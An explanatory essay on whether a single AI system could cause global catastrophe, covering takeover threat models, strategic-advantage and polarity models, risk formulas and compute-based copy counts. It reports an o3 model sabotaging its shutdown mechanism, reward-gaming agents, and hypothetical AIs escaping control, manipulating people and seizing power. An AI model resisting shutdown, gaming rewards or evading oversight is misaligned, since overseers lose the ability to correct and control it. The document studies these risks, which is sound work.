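# Whether one powerful AI system is enough for catastrophe, and who has the computing power to build it

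## What does the question mean, and which terms does it need?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems harm humanity on a global scale, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Experts disagree about how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, some researchers think even extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the abilities needed to cause such harm, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

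The question has two related parts. The first is whether a single AI system could cause a catastrophe if it were capable enough and had harmful goals, or whether that would take many systems acting together or going wrong at once. The second is who has the computing power to build a system that dangerous. If a single system is enough, everyone able to build one is a possible source of catastrophe, so it matters a great deal how many such builders there are, who they are and how carefully they work. One builder's failure may be enough even if all the others are careful. If it takes many systems, the danger lies more in how AI systems interact once they are widely used, and a list of the largest builders is less informative.

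### Models, systems and copies

An AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths are called weights. In training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first phase uses general material and takes weeks or months. Later phases refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a job is called inference.

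A model only turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model with the software and tools that let it act. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and access to the web. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, using a memory, a browser or control of a computer.

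Weights are data, so a computer can duplicate them exactly. After training a model, a company can run as many instances of it in parallel as its chips allow, and each running instance is a copy. Copies start out identical but may receive different instructions and build up different memories. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run copies of it, and the developer cannot recall them.

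### Measuring compute

Compute is the computing power needed to develop, train and run AI. It comes mainly from specialised chips, and the first phase of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred million billion billion operations) in 2025, according to the expert report cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

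A chip's speed, by contrast, is a rate, measured in operations per second. Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, uses the H100-equivalent. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a quantity of another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

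Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The total has grown quickly since. According to a later Epoch AI count, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The unit is rough because a chip's real performance differs from its specification sheet. Inference also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which is why Epoch AI published a separate index of inference capacity in November 2026. In most of the sales estimates, the high end is about twice the low end, so small differences between companies' totals mean little.

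"Who has the compute?" can have two answers, because the company that uses the chips is often not the one that owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do not own the chips they use to train and run those models. Many of the chips belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that have very large data centres.

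Compute also affects what a dangerous system could do once it exists. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) points out that a system that obtained more chips could run more copies of itself, run them faster or train new AI systems.

### Misalignment, takeover and lesser harm

A system is misaligned if its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. This can happen by accident: a developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real aim, or the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

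Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model is reasonably accurate about what gaining power over humans would achieve.

Takeover means that one or more AI systems permanently remove humanity's power to decide its own future. A system has a decisive strategic advantage if its attempt at takeover would succeed. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, which requires a technological or other advantage large enough for complete world domination. The term describes only what a system could do, so a benevolent system might have such an advantage and never use it. A group of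 systems can also have a decisive strategic advantage together when no member has one alone.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. According to the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have brought world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The lead therefore matters a good deal, meaning how far the most capable system is ahead of the next, in months or in capability. A lead could grow through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next.

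An AI system could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world, for example by destroying civilisation along with the data centres it ran on. Sotala therefore added the term "major strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to pose a risk of global catastrophe, with ten million or more deaths. Carlsmith's argument also includes a threshold lower than domination. One of his premises is that misaligned systems will seek power in ways that together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. A separate premise, which a reader can reject while accepting the first, is that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of practically everyone.

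The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also classes false statements, faulty code and other everyday failures as reliability problems, which are different in kind from a severe loss of control. Its experts distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control gradually weakens.

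### One dominant power or several

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton need not be a machine, since a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would also qualify. It need not be bad either, though Bostrom warned that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation.

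The terms unipolar and multipolar apply this idea to AI. A unipolar world is dominated by one AI system or its owner, while a multipolar world has several with comparable power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who have tried to model which is more likely, tentatively regard a multipolar outcome as safer. They suppose that each new superintelligent system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity's chances are one in ten. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and people may keep some influence as part of a coalition. But people may also die in a long war between the machines, which is the main reason the two philosophers are cautious.

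The arithmetic works only if the systems' goals are independent. A million copies of one model with the same goals count as one system, however many chips they run on. Models from different companies might not be fully independent either, if the companies trained them in similar ways. Deciding whether a world has one powerful AI system or many therefore requires a rule for counting systems.

### What counts as one system

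*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an invented story set in 2030. A man lets his AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, sends out a cluster of small open-source agents and coordinates with the assistant that manages the house. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The number of AI actors involved depends on how they are counted. The main agent and its copies could count as one or as eighteen, and the whole group of systems worked together closely enough that it might also count as one.

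The three authors, who are interested in legal liability, argue that agents should be counted by their goals. Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if both are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and only a law that treats them as one agent can restrain them.

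Carlsmith has offered a similar rule with an extra condition, though he admits he has not worked it out in detail. He tends to count AI instances as one agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world, whichever of them brings it about, and also share a lineage. Copies of the same weights share a lineage, as do updated versions that keep the old goals and new systems that an old one has trained to have those goals. He compares the instances to human clones. An altruist's clones count as one agent with the original because they all want the same things for the world, whereas a selfish person's clones are separate agents because each pursues its own interests. A friend who happens to have the altruist's values is also a separate agent, because the friend does not share the altruist's lineage.

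The choice of rule changes the count:

| Case | By model | By copy | By shared goals | By shared goals and lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of one model, all working for the same outcome | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies of one model, each with the goal of keeping itself running | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One copy each of two rival companies' models, with the same goal for the world | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

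The thousand self-preserving copies would compete for the same chips, even though their weights are identical. The rival companies' models are a harder case. Bostrom would allow them to count as one agency, since he thinks a singleton could form just because all advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same values. Carlsmith's rule treats them as separate, which is better for the question of catastrophe because whether systems from different companies would find each other and cooperate is a factual question, and a definition that groups them together would assume the answer. "One system" therefore means all the copies and successors of a model that pursue the same goals.

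"One system" may consist of a million copies in data centres on several continents, together with the new models they have trained. A takeover by such a system is far easier to believe than a takeover by one program on one machine, so some of the disagreement about single-system takeover may come from people picturing different things.

The rule also depends on goals, which are hard to observe. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-concern to their copies. The evidence is thin, because the warning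 combined two pieces of information and because o3 also resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself", so wording alone can change the result.

### Sufficient, necessary or likeliest

People who say that catastrophe could come from one AI system may mean that one system is sufficient, that one system is necessary, or that one system is the most likely cause. One system is sufficient if, when misaligned and capable enough, it could cause the catastrophe without help from other AI systems. One system is necessary if catastrophe can happen only when a single system causes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, with 3 percentage points from lone systems and 7 from either groups of systems or correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong in the same way at about the same time without coordinating. One system is then sufficient,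 but it is neither necessary nor the most likely cause.

Carlsmith rejects the idea that catastrophe requires a single powerful AI system. The risk he describes is that humans permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He notes that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless in it. He also does not think the danger requires an intelligence explosion or one actor far ahead of the rest. In 2021 he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures cover catastrophes caused by one system or by many, so neither can be used as the probability of a takeover by one system.

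Sotala likewise treats the number of AI systems as one variable among several. In one of his scenarios, a single escaped system secretly gathers resources and then attacks. In another, companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. In a third, many fairly weak systems attack humanity early, each because a stronger rival might otherwise attack first, and they do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. Any of the three would be catastrophic, so ruling out the first would not rule out catastrophe.

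If "capable enough" simply means "able to take over", then it is true by definition that one capable enough AI system is sufficient for catastrophe. The claim is informative only if it includes a forecast that somebody will build a system whose abilities exceed everything the rest of the world, including other AI systems, could use against it at the time. A critic can grant that a vastly superior system would win and still deny that any system will ever be that far ahead.

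## Why would one system be enough?

The claim that one AI system could cause a catastrophe combines several claims, and a reader may accept some and reject others. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. People can build an AI system that exceeds humans in the skills that bring power, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and the development of new technology.
2. Such a system may have harmful goals, either by accident or because somebody gives it such goals.
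3. Such a system can reach a position from which an attempt to seize control, or to do comparable harm, would succeed.
4. In that position it needs no allies, so it is enough that this one system tries.

All four premises must hold for the same system. A highly capable system with harmless goals does not pose this kind of danger, and neither does a malicious one that its owner can switch off.

### How the argument developed

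Bostrom laid much of the groundwork in a 2012 paper. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the paper and the objections to it in *Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Omohundro put forward in 2008, holds that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with many different final goals. Even a system whose only aim was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants and pay for computers. In a 2014 book, Bostrom argued that a system far more intelligent than the smartest humans would plausibly get the power it sought, and that it might disempower people to stop them from interfering.

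Both theses have critics. Müller and Cannon argue that only a system able to reflect on its own goals would threaten humanity, and that such a system would seek ethical coherence and so might abandon a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues answer that people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. Goertzel's criticism is harder to dismiss. He points out that safety depends on the goals real systems will acquire, which human intentions and training methods constrain, so a thesis about all possible goals is little help in predicting the likely ones.

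There is better evidence that training can go wrong in ordinary ways, as it did with the agent that ignored the moved coin. In another case, developers rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. That failure is very different from an attempt to gain power, though.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of the danger, argues that developers therefore have to get alignment right on what he calls the first critical try, the first time they run a system so intelligent that, if misaligned, it would kill everyone. Engineers normally improve a design by watching it fail. Developers can do this with weaker AI systems, but if a system at that level failed, nobody would be left to try again. His examples of such a system include one that could get onto the internet without permission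 and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacked.

Carlsmith ties this idea to decisive strategic advantage. A takeover attempt would fail until a system has such an advantage, but after that people are safe only as long as the system chooses not to try. He doubts that the change will have a clear date, since the chance of success may rise gradually from one system to the next and developers may not know when it has become high. Even if people survive the first dangerous system, somebody may then build a more powerful one. But he does not think the situation is inevitable, because people can try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single system could ever win.

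In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets out the argument as definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behavior could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity. His first hypothesis is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. His second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass humans, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.

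Bengio claims that if both hypotheses are true, people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, so people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they learn the principles of superintelligence. He concedes that they might not build one, and that someone may yet solve alignment.

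Bengio thinks the simplest route to disaster is for one or a few genocidal people to build such a system on purpose. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise and destroys a city or a region, whereas many people might be able to follow a published recipe for a rogue AI. Disaster could also happen by accident. An AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the population, because humans are the main obstacle and its instructions did not clearly define harm.

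The weak point of Bengio's derivation is the step from intelligence to catastrophe. He treats it as nearly a matter of definition that a system smarter than all humans, with goals that leave out human welfare, could do catastrophic harm. He does not explain there how it would get past police forces, armies and the people who run its data centre. He fills some of this gap in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic. The system could manipulate or pay people, and organised criminals might carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that their client was an AI. Unplugging it could be difficult because it might gain power too fast or too quietly for anyone to react, because software is easy to copy, and because people who depended on its services might resist.

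### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity. They differ in how many systems would have to misbehave and how closely those systems would have to work together.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | What it takes to end in disaster | Prospects for avoiding it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from any other | That system tries | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
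| Coordination | A group of systems could take over together and is able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose power if a group of systems all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power in harmful ways within that period | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
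| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if they all did so over a long period | All of them seek power in harmful ways at some time in that longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice each case and correct it |

One system is enough only if it has a unilateral advantage. Suppose that each of two systems has a 10% chance of trying to take over. If just one of them has a unilateral advantage, the chance of a successful attempt is 10%. If takeover needs both systems, and they choose independently, the chance is 1%. If they always made the same choice, it would be 10% again.

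The time between attempts also matters when systems act separately. If two of them seek power six months apart, people may regain full control from the first before the second begins, but they may not if the gap is only a few days. A lone system with a unilateral advantage leaves people no such interval, so safety depends entirely on what that system chooses to do.

### A formula for the risk

Bengio's dialogue opens with a poll that breaks the risk into four statements. All of them assume that society makes no relevant change to its structure or regulations.

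- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such a system to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
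- D: Even if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

If PA, PB, PC and PD are the probabilities of these statements, the risk of catastrophe is roughly:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

PA is the chance that the technology exists and is affordable. In the middle term, 1 − PB is the chance that nobody gives the AI a catastrophic instruction, and 1 − PC is the chance that nobody makes it dangerously misaligned. Multiplying them gives the chance of avoiding both, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one happens. The last term, 1 − PD, is the chance that the defences fail. Bengio's wording of B and C refers to "someone on Earth", so a single careless or malicious person is enough.

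Bengio leaves the values to the reader. As an illustration, let PA, PB and PC each be 0.5 and let PD be 0.8. The middle term is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075, or 7.5%. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| PA rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 9% |
| PB or PC rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 8% |
| PD falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 11.25% |
| PA rises to 1 | 15% |
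| PB or PC rises to 1 | 10% |
| PD falls to 0 | 37.5% |

The quality of the defences affects the result most. A ten-point fall in PD raises the chance that they fail from 20% to 30%, which increases the risk by half. This depends partly on the starting values. If PD began at 0.5, a ten-point fall would raise the risk by only a fifth, the same as a ten-point rise in PA. PB and PC have less effect because either route to harmful goals is enough. If nobody gave an AI a genocidal instruction, accidents would still leave a risk of 5%.

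The formula treats B and C as independent once A is true, which is doubtful, since a society careless about one may be careless about the other. If the two always happened together, the result would be 5%, and if they never did, it would be 10%. The formula also leaves out the important case where only a few giant companies can afford a superhuman system. Statement A would then be false and the formula would give a risk of zero, but any of those companies might still lose control of its system.

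In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting probabilities on such events. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players have an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an exact model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project's long reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, answers that nuclear war has the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore it. Both sides have a point. The 7.5% is worthless as a forecast, but two people with very different estimates can use the formula to find which statement they disagree about.

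### How one model becomes a workforce

Reaching a winning position would take a great deal of work, and the main reason to think one system could do it is that it can be copied. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, while one running instance needs only a few dozen. Those few dozen chips can also handle many conversations at once, so a company can have more copies at work than it has chips.

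A rough calculation shows how many. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Divide the number of operations that a company's chips really perform each second by the number that one copy needs each second:

1,743,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 100 billion × 50) ≈ 17 million copies

The first number is Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute, in H100-equivalents, that OpenAI used in December 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The 90% range is 1,251,000 to 2,185,000, and that uncertainty alone would put the number of copies anywhere from about 13 million to 22 million.

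Every other input is an assumption:

- Each H100-equivalent can perform 10^15 operations a second.
- The chips achieve 10% of that speed in practice, a share known as utilisation.
- The model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights that take part in producing any one token.
- Each active parameter needs 2 operations per token.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses similar inputs for GPT-5: utilisation of about 5% to 30%, between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, and 2 operations per parameter. The result changes a good deal within those ranges:

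| Assumption changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 17 million |
| Utilisation of 5% | 9 million |
| Utilisation of 30% | 52 million |
| 50 billion active parameters | 35 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 6 million |
| 10 tokens a second | 87 million |
| 100 tokens a second | 9 million |
| Half the chips stay on research and training | 9 million |

Half the compute is a realistic share for research and training, since Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between these and inference in 2025. The number of copies ranges from about 1.5 million, with half the chips, 5% utilisation and 300 billion active parameters, to about 105 million, with all the chips, 30% utilisation and 50 billion active parameters. Long documents push the number towards the low end because chips then have to wait for data from memory, which lowers utilisation.

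One running copy of an AI may do more or less work than one person. Epoch AI assumes people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second, so a copy producing 50 tokens a second is about six times as fast. But an AI may need more tokens than a person for the same task. In software tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a human an hour. At 50 tokens a second, producing that many takes between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. Allowing for both ways of counting, and for OpenAI's smaller stock of chips at the time, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the company could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

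Other forecasts are similar or larger. *Counting AGIs* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AI reached human level. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute.

Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, is most concerned about copies that do AI research. One trained model that matched the best human researchers would provide hundreds of thousands of copies that work without rest, possibly all inside one corporation. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier developers at around 10,000 people, and not all of them are researchers. The copies' work could help their system pull ahead of every other.

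Yet the calculation gives only the number of copies a company could run. The company decides which copies to run and what work they do, and it uses most of them to answer customers. To act as one dangerous system, the copies would have to share a harmful goal and divert enough of their work towards it without the company noticing.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) disputes that greater intelligence brings greater power. It compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes this to knowledge accumulated by earlier generations and to systems, such as banking, that let huge numbers of people cooperate, and hardly at all to his own intelligence. On this argument, there is little reason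 to expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them.

This objection is strong against takeover by one copy but much weaker against takeover by millions. Grace accepts that the total quantity of AI thought matters. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations, they probably could. She also guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. On the calculation above, 1% of the copies OpenAI could run is about 170,000, more than the staff of the Manhattan Project. They would still need people or machines to build the factories,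 and thinking faster would not shorten an experiment that has to run for a month.

Grace also argues that power depends on what other people allow. AI systems do not own property or vote, their owners keep whatever the systems earn, and people have good reason to distrust AI. She offers some evidence that intelligence does not reliably overcome such handicaps. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

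But we can learn little from these comparisons about a system that can both persuade people and make a million copies of itself, since an elephant cannot persuade a gnat and a clever employee cannot copy herself. The lack of legal rights may not last as a barrier either. Bales and colleagues point out that people may willingly hand over power to AI because it is useful, such as by giving it control of a military's drones.

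Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general form of this objection. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say intelligence is the wrong property to study because it is hard to define and impossible to measure on a single scale. They focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and say technology has greatly increased the power of humans. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

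The AI Futures Project replies that size is hard to define too. A long, thin snake may or may not be bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. This answers the complaint that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless, but it does not show that more intelligence brings more power, which premise 3 requires. Carlsmith and Bales avoid having to define intelligence by writing directly about the tasks that bring power. It is still unclear how far ahead of humans a system could get at those tasks, and how much that would help it.

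Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often can't go far beyond human performance. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Much of what happens in these areas is random, so humans may already be near the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. In 1980, the best forecasters seemed to be professional pundits. Philip Tetlock later found a small group of people who did better, and teams with better tools have since improved on their results. Past estimates of the limit were therefore too low, but we can't tell from this history how much room for improvement remains.

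Grace also argues that an AI that outperforms an unaided person may hardly outperform a person with equally advanced AI tools. An agent that made art in 2022 would have worked far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps not much faster than an artist of 2022 who used an image generator. To have a decisive advantage, a system must therefore beat people who use the best available AI. How well those tools protect people depends on whether the tools remain trustworthy and how far they lag behind the system.

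The two sides also differ over oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect auditing and real-time monitoring to keep AI under control without perfect alignment. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level. For more capable AI, it compares them to a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a national intelligence agency. It expects AI to improve itself past human level within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that forecast and expect AI to affect society gradually, as earlier technologies did. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

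### Does the argument prove too much about corporations?

Grace says most of the argument still works if you replace "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, they can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they seek power. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end human civilisation. If the argument is wrong about corporations, it may be wrong about AI too.

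Bengio uses the same comparison to make the opposite point. Society wants useful goods and services from companies but instructs them to maximise profit within the law. So they look for loopholes and lobby for laws that suit them, and more powerful companies do this better. He asks readers to imagine corporations smarter than any today, running without human employees.

Carlsmith's reply is also based on the missing employees. A corporation can do more than any of its members, but it is still limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways an entirely non-human organisation would not be. Its staff can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Grace foresaw this reply and insists that, if such differences are what make corporations safe, the argument about AI has to include them.

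She is right, and premise 3 needs an addition. To reach a winning position, a system must either do without human help or get it by payment, threats or deception. At present AI systems depend on people to supply electricity, replace broken chips and run laboratories, so they share some of a corporation's weaknesses. A system whose goal was to rule the world would have to overcome that dependence before it could safely get rid of humans, but one instructed only to kill as many people as possible would not, because it would not need to keep anything running afterwards.

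## Could one system get far enough ahead of all the others?

A system's opponents will be using AI too, so whether one system is enough for catastrophe is largely a question of how far ahead it is. A three-month lead may be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how much AI progresses in that time.

### Sudden and local, or gradual and broad?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion inside one project, possibly a small one. The project's AI might improve its own design and go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, while the rest of the world carried on as before. He based this partly on evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the Moon. A modest change in design may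 therefore bring an enormous change in ability.

Hanson replied that ability consists of a great many separate pieces of knowledge, and that no single project could find them faster than the whole world. Innovators trade, and their rivals copy them. When farming and later industry sped up economic growth, the gains spread before the pioneers could take over the world. Hanson accepted that progress could be extremely fast, but denied that it would all happen in one place. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, and that after the next such change it might double every month or faster.

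Yudkowsky answered that AI projects would have little to trade, because a component made for one design would be useless in another. He added that no earlier economy had contained a machine that redesigned itself. Progress since then has partly supported both sides. One general method of training now produces skill in law, chemistry and programming, so developers did not have to build each skill separately. But the best systems come from large companies with rivals close behind, and no small project has moved far ahead of everyone else.

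### The polarity problem

One project could also win if takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it, were not sudden. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2019 essay that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage in a takeoff lasting years. A lead can last longer in a slow takeoff, and the leading project only needs to stay far enough ahead for long enough to use its advantage.

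Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar result with a formula. They use the name "polarity problem" for the task of working out how likely a unipolar outcome is, assuming that somebody builds at least one general AI that seeks power strategically. Their basic model has two such systems and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from a system's creation until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
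- Lag time is the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long the first system then needs to carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long the second system needs to protect itself.

The first system can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the first system wins if:

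attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the first system needs 30 days to carry out an attack and the second needs 10 days to prepare a defence. If the second system lags the first by 15 days, its defence is ready five days before the attack, but if it lags by 25 days, the defence is five days too late. In practice these times are uncertain. If the attack time, the defence time and the lag each vary independently and normally around their averages, with a standard deviation of three days, the first system wins about 17% of the time when the average lag is 15 days and 83% when it is 25.

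Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days. Their illustrative probabilities then imply at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. The figure shows how to use the model and is not a forecast. The model also simplifies a lot by assuming that the first system always attacks as soon as it can, there is only one round, nobody bargains and people do not intervene.

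It also gives both systems the same takeoff time. A rival that starts three months late but needs two months less for takeoff ends up only one month behind. Although takeoff time cancels out of the formula, the speed of progress still affects the outcome, because faster research could shorten the attack and make each month of lag a bigger disadvantage.

### How months become years

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, explains this last effect on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and users can swap ChatGPT for Claude without losing much. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with such a lead when AI matches human researchers would quickly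 develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. The only AI able to protect people from that company's AI might then be the company's own.

If research runs at ten times its usual pace, a three-month lead equals 30 months of ordinary progress. That is about the time between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 and the best models of November 2026.

The follower will not stand still, however. Suppose that the leader reaches the tenfold pace at month 0 and the follower is three months behind. Six months later, the gap could have any of these sizes:

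| What happens | Gap at month 6, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| The follower stays at the ordinary pace | 57 |
| The follower reaches the tenfold pace three months after the leader | 30 |
| The same, but the leader falls back to the ordinary pace at month 4 | 12 |
| The follower learns of and adopts every discovery one month after the leader makes it | 10 |
| The follower steals the leader's model at month 5 and then progresses half as fast as the leader | 5 |

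A follower that speeds up on its own stops the gap from growing but does not narrow it. The two developers are still three months apart, and each of those months now brings as much progress as ten did before. The gap narrows if the leader reaches some limit first. In the third case, it is back to three months by month 7, so the leader would have had only a short time to use its advantage.

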